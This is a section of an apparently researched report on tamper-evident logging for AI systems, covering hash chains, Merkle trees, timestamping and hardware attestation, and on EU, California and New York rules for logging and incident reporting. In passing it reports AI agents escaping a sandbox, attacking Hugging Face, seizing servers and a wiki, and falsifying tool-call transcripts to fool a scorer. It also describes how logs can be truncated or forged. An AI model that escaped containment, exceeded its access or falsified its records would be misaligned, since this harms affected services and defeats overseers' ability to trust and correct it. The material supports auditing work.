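Whoever runs the log can easily replace the hashes. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI-assisted work, reports chaining about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, an employee could edit the second entry of a million-entry log and rebuild the chain from there in under half a minute. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with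 something stored outside it.

Mixing a secret key into every hash stops people who don't have the key from rebuilding the chain to hide a change. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking a keyed chain detected tampering in all 500 trials, which covered five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions and swapped entries. But anyone who has the key can rebuild the chain, and an outside examiner needs the same key to check it.

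The company can digitally sign the log's head with a private key. An examiner, or anyone else, can then check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to produce new signatures. The company can't easily disown a log it has signed, but it can still change the log and sign the new version.

To catch the company, someone else must receive the head before the company has a reason to cheat. The chatbot could have sent the woman's phone a signed copy of h₄ along with its answer. If the company later produced a log of the exchange that ended in a different hash, she could prove that the log had changed.

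A company can also get a trusted timestamp. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), usually cited as RFC 3161, describes the protocol. The company sends the head to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the conversation. The timestamp proves that the hashed data existed before that time, so an employee who edits the log on 5 March cannot get an honest authority to date the edited version 3 March. A company could get timestamps for two versions on 3 March and later show whichever suited it, but it would have to write the false version before anyone complained.

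The timestamping service might also be dishonest. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed procedures that make backdating infeasible even if the service colludes. One links different customers' documents in a single chain, so that a backdated document would have to fit between others that the service had already certified. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Its current hash appeared in the New York Times, so that nobody could replace the published hash without recalling every printed copy.

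Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain why publication works. To show that a document existed before some moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. To show that it was created after some moment, the owner must include something in it that nobody could have predicted earlier. Logging software could do both by including in an entry the random number that a public service announces each minute, and publishing the log's head a minute later. Investigators would then know to within a couple of minutes when the software wrote the entry, even if the company's clock was wrong.

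Write-once storage protects a log more directly, by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that its security depends on the device working correctly, and many products enforce the rule only through software on ordinary disks. Write-once storage is still worth combining with outside copies of the head, because a mismatched head shows that the log has changed but can't restore the original words, which a write-once copy may still contain.

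### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one entry belongs to a large log. To check entry 2 of a million, an examiner has to recompute every later link. Even if each link covers only a hash of the entry's text, the company must supply almost a million hashes, or about 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. In this tree for the chatbot's log, H means SHA-256, and A, B, C and D are the hashes of the four entries.

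```
                 root = H(AB ‖ CD)
                /                 \
        AB = H(A ‖ B)         CD = H(C ‖ D)
         /       \             /       \
        A         B           C         D
     system     user        tool      output
     prompt    prompt       call
```

The company can use an inclusion proof to show that the tool call was in the log. It gives the examiner the tool call and two hashes, D and AB. The examiner hashes the tool call to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches a root that the woman or a timestamping authority already holds, the tool call was in the log when the company issued that root.

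Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A company could use this proof to authenticate one injured user's chat without showing the examiner anyone else's.

The tree can also provide a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the woman asks a follow-up question and the chatbot answers, adding entries E and F. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to EF. The company gives her EF, and she combines it with the old root on her phone. If she gets the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. When the entries divide less evenly, the proof needs more hashes, but it stays small even for a very large log.

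### Logs that outsiders can check

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assumed in 2009 that the organisation running the log could not be trusted and that auditors would keep challenging it. The organisation would have to prove that particular events were still in the log and that the current log was consistent with the version it had shown before. Their prototype could record more than 1,750 events a second and answer more than 8,000 audits a second. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same approach to AI agents' actions, reports that the proof took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

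Such logs are best known for recording website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. A certificate authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked may issue a certificate to someone who doesn't own the site. Under RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), authorities submit certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. A 2021 IETF draft of the standard, also titled *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, treats failure to provide this proof as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

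Most people would not want their chats in a public log, but a company could publish only the roots. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers eventually to reject certificates that weren't in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log all of them. In the advisory firm example, the trading tool could similarly reject any order without a log receipt, so the assistant could not use it to make an unlogged trade. This would help less with bad advice, because a client can act on an answer without a receipt.

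A dishonest company could keep two trees, showing the woman one that contains "Yes, that's safe" and the regulator another that contains "No, avoid ibuprofen". Both would pass every consistency check, because each would be consistent with its own earlier versions. But if the woman and the regulator compared roots, they would see that the company had signed two different roots for logs of the same length, which would prove the deception.

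People rarely compare roots on their own. One solution is to have independent witnesses check and countersign each new root, and to reject any root without enough signatures. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe transparency logs as preventing inconsistent views of history, which is too optimistic unless witnesses or users compare the roots.

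### Stolen keys and deleted endings

Someone who steals the signing key can rewrite any entries whose hashes nobody outside has seen. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect entries made before a break-in. In methods of this kind, the software uses a new secret key for each entry, computes the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old one. Since nobody can reverse the hash, an intruder who breaks in at entry 1,001 cannot work out the keys for the first 1,000. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to check the whole log.

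With this on OpenAI's Artifactory server, the agents that took control of it on 13 July could not have altered earlier entries without detection, as long as the old keys had been deleted. They could still have written whatever they liked from then on, which no cryptography can prevent. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the public cannot verify logs that rely on shared secret keys, and that the public-key versions available at the time needed a lot of computing resources.

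Cutting off the end of a log is easier than rewriting the middle. If the company deletes the last entry, the chatbot's answer, the other three still form a valid chain, and the chatbot appears to have crashed before answering. The perfect score in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* doesn't cover this case, because the deletion test removed an entry from the middle.

In Sharif's format, every session should end with a closing record that contains a hash covering the session and, preferably, the number of entries. A missing closing record is a reason to investigate, but a crash can also leave a session without one. Sending the head to an outside party every minute protects the log better, because nobody can then delete entries logged before the last head was sent without being found out.

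### Signed statements from secure hardware

With the methods described so far, the company could still run altered logging software. Hardware attestation, which can also help identify the model behind a service, can expose this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a hash of the program's code together with data from the program, such as the log's current head.

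Kuehlewind and Birkholz explain how attestation complements a transparency log. Attestation helps show that a record is authentic by identifying the software and configuration that produced it, and the log shows that the record existed when its owner says it did.

Neither would have caught the Dalmellington bug, because attested hardware would have signed Horizon's false entries too.

Researchers have also broken the hardware protections. In 2025, several teams attacked servers by placing a cheap device between the processor and its memory, and some of them extracted keys used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran. In January 2026, researchers described a processor flaw that let whoever controlled the host machine interfere with protected programs without opening the case. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like this with updates,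 but they generally don't promise protection against physical tampering.

This gap is serious in AI incidents because the company under investigation may own the servers. Investigators should use attestation to support a log, not to replace copies held elsewhere. The log should also record the chip type and the version of its built-in software so that investigators can tell whether a flaw discovered later affects the evidence.

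### Proposals for AI agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, received several drafts on agent logs in 2026. Anyone can submit a draft, so submission alone does not mean the IETF supports it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has advanced further than most proposals because an IETF working group has adopted it and continued it under a new name. The new version requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the new version's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing where the agent sent a confidential file.

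The drafts differ on how much text to keep. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record that contains the prompts, tool calls, outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. Its explicit aim is for these records to keep their value as evidence across chains of custody. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores only their hashes. In the warfarin case, the first format would preserve the words "Yes, that's safe", while Sharif's would preserve only their hash and need a separate store for the text.

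Sharif also requires a high-risk system to record the authorisation before it sends a message, moves money or changes anything else outside itself, and to add a second record afterwards. This is a good rule for the financial assistant, whose software might otherwise write the record of a policy check after the trade. The company could still backdate an entry, so the first record needs a timestamp from outside the company.

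The proposals also differ on who should write the log. Sharif lets agents record themselves in low-trust settings but recommends a separate recorder elsewhere because it has no incentive to omit anything, though that may not hold if the same company runs both. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has a governance platform sign the entries so that an agent cannot forge or omit its own, but those entries cover the agent's creation, status changes and revocation, not its daily work. An April draft submitted to the IETF calls for an independent custodian because operators can change logs they control. This draft comes closest to addressing the problem in the Tesla and OpenAI cases, where the company under suspicion held most of the records.

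Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to tamper-evident logging. *AuditWeave*'s hash chain took about 22 microseconds per event, which is 93 times as long as adding entries to a list in memory, but a model typically takes thousands of times longer than that to respond. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second for a Merkle tree system designed for small devices, using less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) also found that the overhead per event is small and predictable when every event gets a record of the same size.

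*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains and Merkle trees, and publishes hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers copy. It explicitly lists completeness as a "non-goal", because the system protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives all of them.

### What the log never received

Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot remove this limit. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both approved, and logged both. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, with the same hashes, signatures and outside timestamps. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so they can never safely conclude that the claim is true.

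The firm therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway through which every email must pass. In Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four. The mismatch doesn't show whether the agent bypassed its log, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account. But an investigator would know that something was missing and could look for a record of who sent the fourth email.

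Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on working software in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the records kept by a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and then made the harness write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never produced in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

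The researchers also kept a separate ledger that the harness couldn't change. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded which programs ran and which files changed. Entries found only in the ledger revealed omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record revealed inventions or alterations. The comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a harder test, with the rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People who read altered records without the ledger noticed only 37% of them.

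The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. The saved records looked orderly, and a hash chain would have protected them without revealing the gaps.

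Dai and colleagues then had a harness falsify what the model received as well. It changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the false result also entered the ledger of messages. The other part of the ledger had recorded the test program's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. This is a good reason to record what an agent does to a computer separately from what the model reads and writes.

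Signed receipts for tool calls are a simpler safeguard. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs each tool signs a record of the call and its result. An investigator can then catch an agent that reports five results when the receipt shows three. Receipts could have exposed the tool-call records that OpenAI's agents falsified, provided the agents couldn't access the signing key. A call that bypassed the receipt software would leave no receipt.

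None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Adding one need not take much space, since the essential contents of their ledger were only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. (Their actual storage came to 2.78 times, because some harnesses rewrote whole files at every step.)

Independence is the harder requirement. Their method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. They partly tested this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. A firm that rents a model can have its records checked this way. When OpenAI runs its own agents on its own models, there is no separate provider, so investigators need records from the outside services the agents contacted, as they did with Hugging Face.

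### Deleting text from a permanent log

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with a user's right to have personal data deleted. If the company removes a user's question from a hash chain, the chain breaks. The company can avoid this by storing only a hash of the question in the log and keeping the text in a separate database, where it can be deleted. But if the question is short, someone could recover it from a plain hash by hashing guesses until one matches.

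Adding a secret random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing prevents this. The company stores the salt with the text and destroys both when the woman asks for deletion. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can test guesses against it without the salt. Sharif's format defines its hashes without salts. The draft says nobody can reverse the hash of an entry's full content, but someone may be able to guess a short entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.

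Companies can instead encrypt each user's text with a separate key and later destroy the key. The encrypted text can then remain on backups and write-once storage that the company may be unable to erase. This method works only if the company destroys every copy of the key and nobody later breaks the encryption. In *aiAuthZ*, the system clears the encrypted text itself after the retention period and adds an entry recording that it did so. The chain still verifies because it covers hashes of the content, not the encrypted text.

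To delete a whole record, Sharif's method replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps its position, time and original hash. The tombstone shows an examiner that the company deleted something and when, but not whether a user asked for the deletion. The company should also keep the user's request, because otherwise it could use privacy law as an excuse to erase awkward entries.

After any of these deletions, the log may still show that the woman asked the chatbot something at 9:14 pm, that it looked something up, and that it answered, but it no longer shows what the answer was. Her own export could supply the answer, but once the salt is gone nobody can check the export against the log. If the company gave her the salt with each conversation, she could still prove what the chatbot had told her after the company deleted its own copy.

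That wouldn't help someone harmed by another person's conversations. If the man who stalked Jane Doe had deleted his chats under such a system, the log might show when he used ChatGPT but not whether it had encouraged him. Some researchers have treated protection from legal demands as a benefit of deletion. *Vanish*, a 2009 paper by Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, proposed self-destructing data to protect old emails and other private files from "legal attacks" as well as thieves. Preservation orders need to cover encryption keys and salts as well as logs, because a company that keeps every entry but lets the keys expire on schedule will have nothing readable to produce.

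## What the EU AI Act and other laws require to be logged and preserved

Preserving encryption keys helps little if the company never recorded the conversation. In most of the cases so far, companies decided for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets some rules for both, but these don't apply yet and will cover fewer systems than many people assume.

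### Which systems the logging rules cover

The rules cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

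Most of the systems in the earlier cases would fall outside these rules. Annex III includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice, so the advisory firm's assistant probably isn't high-risk. EU financial law separately requires investment firms to keep many client communications for five years. A woman's question about warfarin doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intended. The logging articles don't apply to the part of Annex I that covers cars, which have their own recording rules.

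For the systems that are covered, five articles matter most to an investigator.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation and quality management records for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
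| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, and tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause |

### When the rules apply

The first four of these articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

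Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. That is closer to what will happen in practice, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 today.

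The exemption for older systems has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the logging requirements. An investigator will need to know when the first copy was sold and whether any later update was a significant change, and the company will hold most of the evidence of both.

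### What a high-risk system has to record

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. Its suggestions include giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, which would let an investigator trace a model back to the data it learned from. But a provider could reasonably argue that much less is enough to comply.

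The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a police watch list. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the minimum log for these systems contains:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system checked;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

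BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide to the Act, wrongly presents roughly the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A company that followed it for hiring software would log fields that make little sense there and might omit the score.

Suppose a camera wrongly matches a man to someone on a watch list, and the police arrest him. The log must contain his image and the names of the officers who confirmed the match, but it needn't contain the similarity score, the threshold for a match or the software version. If the log identifies the watch list only by name and the police later remove the matching photograph, it may be impossible to tell why the system confused the two men.

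The log also needn't keep images of people the system didn't match. This protects the privacy of people who just walked past the camera, but investigators can't use the required log to find out how often the system missed someone on the list.

Article 12 does not require hashing, signatures or any other tamper-evident method, and the Act does not require a company to store a copy of the logs with anyone else. A provider could meet the six-month rule with an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit.

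ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, is meant to supply some of the missing detail. It sets out logging capabilities, requirements and a common structure for describing events. The standard was still a draft in 2025, when the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were preparing their own version, prEN ISO/IEC 24970. Once the Commission published a reference to the European version in the EU's Official Journal, companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covered. The EU cited delays to standards in general as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

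### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Providers and deployers must both keep logs, but only those under their control. If an employer uses hiring software that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the full logs while the employer has only a list of scores. Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. A company therefore can't keep applicants' data for ten years simply because an investigator might want it.

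The ten-year rule covers documents about the system in general, including its design, a description of its training data, signed and dated test reports, and the changes the provider made during its lifetime. An investigator could use them to learn which version was on sale in a given month and how it performed in tests, but not what it did with one person's application. The rule doesn't require the provider to keep old model weights, so it may be impossible to run the old version again.

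Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models, will be able to order a company to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary. This power covers systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can fine companies that disobey. Like the Commission's order to X about Grok, these orders can preserve only material that still exists when the company receives them.

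### Reporting a serious incident under Article 73

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper says businesses have criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

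A provider must normally report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries). The provider may send an incomplete report first, which is sensible because investigators are unlikely to find the cause of a complicated failure in two days.

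The provider must then investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it may not alter the system while investigating, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the rules for preserving the wreckage of a crashed aircraft, but it is much weaker. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so they may have no time to copy anything before the change. Read literally, the restriction also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it is unclear whether it applies to an urgent repair. Nor does it expressly require logs to be kept for longer.

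A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. But the restriction on alterations normally applies only to the provider, so an employer could rewrite its screening instructions to the software before the provider's engineers see the originals.

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these duties and a reporting template in September 2025. It invited comments until 7 November and had expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus changes. Latham & Watkins (2025) put the possible fines at up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and advise companies to prepare measures for preserving evidence. This is good advice because Article 73 gives little detail about how to preserve it.

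### What providers of general-purpose models must record

The most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

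The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to record the dates of an incident, the harm, the people affected, the model involved and the chain of events. They also agree to analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed. These commitments cover much more of what an investigator needs than Article 12 does.

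The Code's deadlines for a first report mostly match those of Article 73, and it adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the incident records for at least five years.

But the Code doesn't require companies to log every conversation, so a company can record an incident's inputs and outputs only if it still has them. If it has deleted the chats, the record it must keep for five years will be incomplete. The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly less reluctant to write down what went wrong.

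### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

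- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last category doesn't require any injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

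A report under SB 53 can be brief. It must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach or keep logs. Its main preservation rule is that developers who redact the safety documents they publish must keep the original text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it defines an incident similarly but allows only 72 hours for a report. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* argues that New York's reporting rule will be more demanding than Europe's. This is true for many incidents, but the EU rules give companies only two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure.

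The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. This requirement would have been more useful to an investigator than a faster deadline, but the amendments appear to have removed it.

| Law or code | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report | What the company must keep |
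|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days | Logs for six months, documentation for 10 years |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Incident records for five years |
| SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years |
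| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No general duty to keep logs |

### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had no duty to tell California about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED said the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

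The second reason is less certain, because the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, while ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Some agents also falsified their transcripts to fool what they thought was an automated scorer. California could argue that this was an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring, but it would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had at least a plausible reason not to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

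KQED pointed out that nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks it is a strong law but that the work isn't finished. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) likewise argues that the attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

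European law sets a lower threshold of harm but has a different gap. MLex (2026) describes an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. This matters for the attack because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

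*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One fact supporting a duty to report is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If every agent had used the unreleased model, the argument for that duty would have been much weaker, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack.

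California law covers a company's internal use of its models but, with one narrow exception, applies only after someone is hurt. The EU can act on less serious harm but may have no authority over an unreleased model. An attack by an unreleased model that injures nobody could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that companies are still unsure when to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case, in which agents took over a wiki. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the AI Office did. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident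 has no effect until then.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first enforcement test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. The newsletter also describes an open letter asking the EU to develop the ability to verify what the companies tell it. To verify their answers, the AI Office would need the underlying logs.

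### Vehicle rules name the fields

Car regulators have been much more specific. The US regulation 49 CFR Part 563 requires event data recorders in passenger cars to store 15 items in a crash, including the car's speed, accelerator and brake use, whether the driver's seat belt was buckled, the timing of the airbags, and the change in speed during the impact. US law doesn't require cars to have a recorder, but nearly all new ones do.

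The regulation also deals with problems that the AI Act leaves open. It sets accuracy limits. For example, the recorded speed must be within 1 km/h. One of the 15 fields states whether the recorder finished writing the file, so an investigator can tell if the data may be incomplete. After an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that nothing can overwrite it. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so police don't have to rely on a technician from the company they are investigating.

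The basic recorder's data would not have settled *Benavides*, though. The required fields cover only the last five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second, and don't include whether a driver-assistance system was on or what it had detected. A 2024 amendment extends the recording period to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten readings a second for later models. The evidence about Autopilot was in the snapshot, which no regulation required Tesla to create.

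The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a standing general order in 2021 that fills part of this gap. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, they generally have five days to report the most serious ones. The order doesn't require cars to record anything new, but companies must state on the report form which software version the car was running and whether video, telematics or recorder data exist. If the order had been in force in 2019, Tesla would have had to say whether it had such data soon after learning of the crash in Key Largo, rather than four years later in a lawsuit.

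UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, comes closest to what an AI investigator would want. The car must record every time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry must include the time, accurate to within a second, and the reason where relevant. The software version in use at the time must be identifiable. The manufacturer must protect the records against manipulation, including deletion, but can choose how.

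These rules are easier to write because cars have a limited number of controls and a crash is easy to detect. Nobody could list every event that matters for all high-risk AI, but hiring software also has a fairly predictable set of events. It receives an application, extracts information, gives a score and passes or rejects the candidate. A regulator could name the fields to log for these events as readily as it has for a lane-keeping system.

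### A rejected applicant complains after eight months

Suppose an employer uses a hiring system that first went on the market in January 2028. On 1 March it rejects a woman's application because it treated her two years of maternity leave as missing work experience. She learns in the autumn that the same thing happened to a friend, and complains on 1 November. The table shows which records must still exist on that date under the AI Act.

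| Record | Minimum period | Guaranteed on 1 November? |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic log of her application | Six months, until 1 September | No |
| Technical documentation, test reports and the system's change history | 10 years after it went on the market | Yes |
| The employer's screening instructions | None specifically | No, unless they were in a log or other required record |
| The model version that scored her | None | No |
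| Her CV and the rejection email | None under the Act | No, though she may have her own copies |

The surviving documents could show an investigator whether the provider had tested for this kind of mistake. They might also describe a later correction for career breaks, which would support her account. But they couldn't show what score she received, whether the software caused the rejection or whether a recruiter had looked at her application. Even if the log had survived, it might not contain this information, since Article 12 doesn't require it.

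Her complaint might start the reporting process. EU law generally treats unfavourable treatment because of maternity leave as sex discrimination, so the rejection could be a serious incident. The employer would have to inform the provider immediately, and the provider would have up to 15 days to report it. Even if both met their deadlines, the log could have been lost two months before anyone knew there was an incident.

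The Act gives her the right to ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. Without the log, the employer may be able to explain only how the system usually works. A court might hold the lack of information against the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that refusing a rejected applicant any access to information can be one of the facts that point to discrimination. But an employer that deleted its logs on schedule has a better excuse than one that refuses to answer.

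If she had complained in July, the log should still have existed, but Articles 19 and 26 would not automatically have stopped its deletion on 1 September. She would have needed to ask the employer and the provider to preserve it, and to request a copy of her personal data under data protection law. If the system had gone on the market in November 2027 and had not changed significantly since, a private employer would have had no duty under the Act to keep any of these records.

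### Lighter duties and longer records

The European Union justified the delay mainly by cost. Companies were preparing for the rules without the standards that would tell them how to comply, and those that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to rebuild their logs once the standards appeared. Many countries also hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A five-person company shouldn't need a compliance department to sell software that sorts CVs. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies submit simpler technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger ones.

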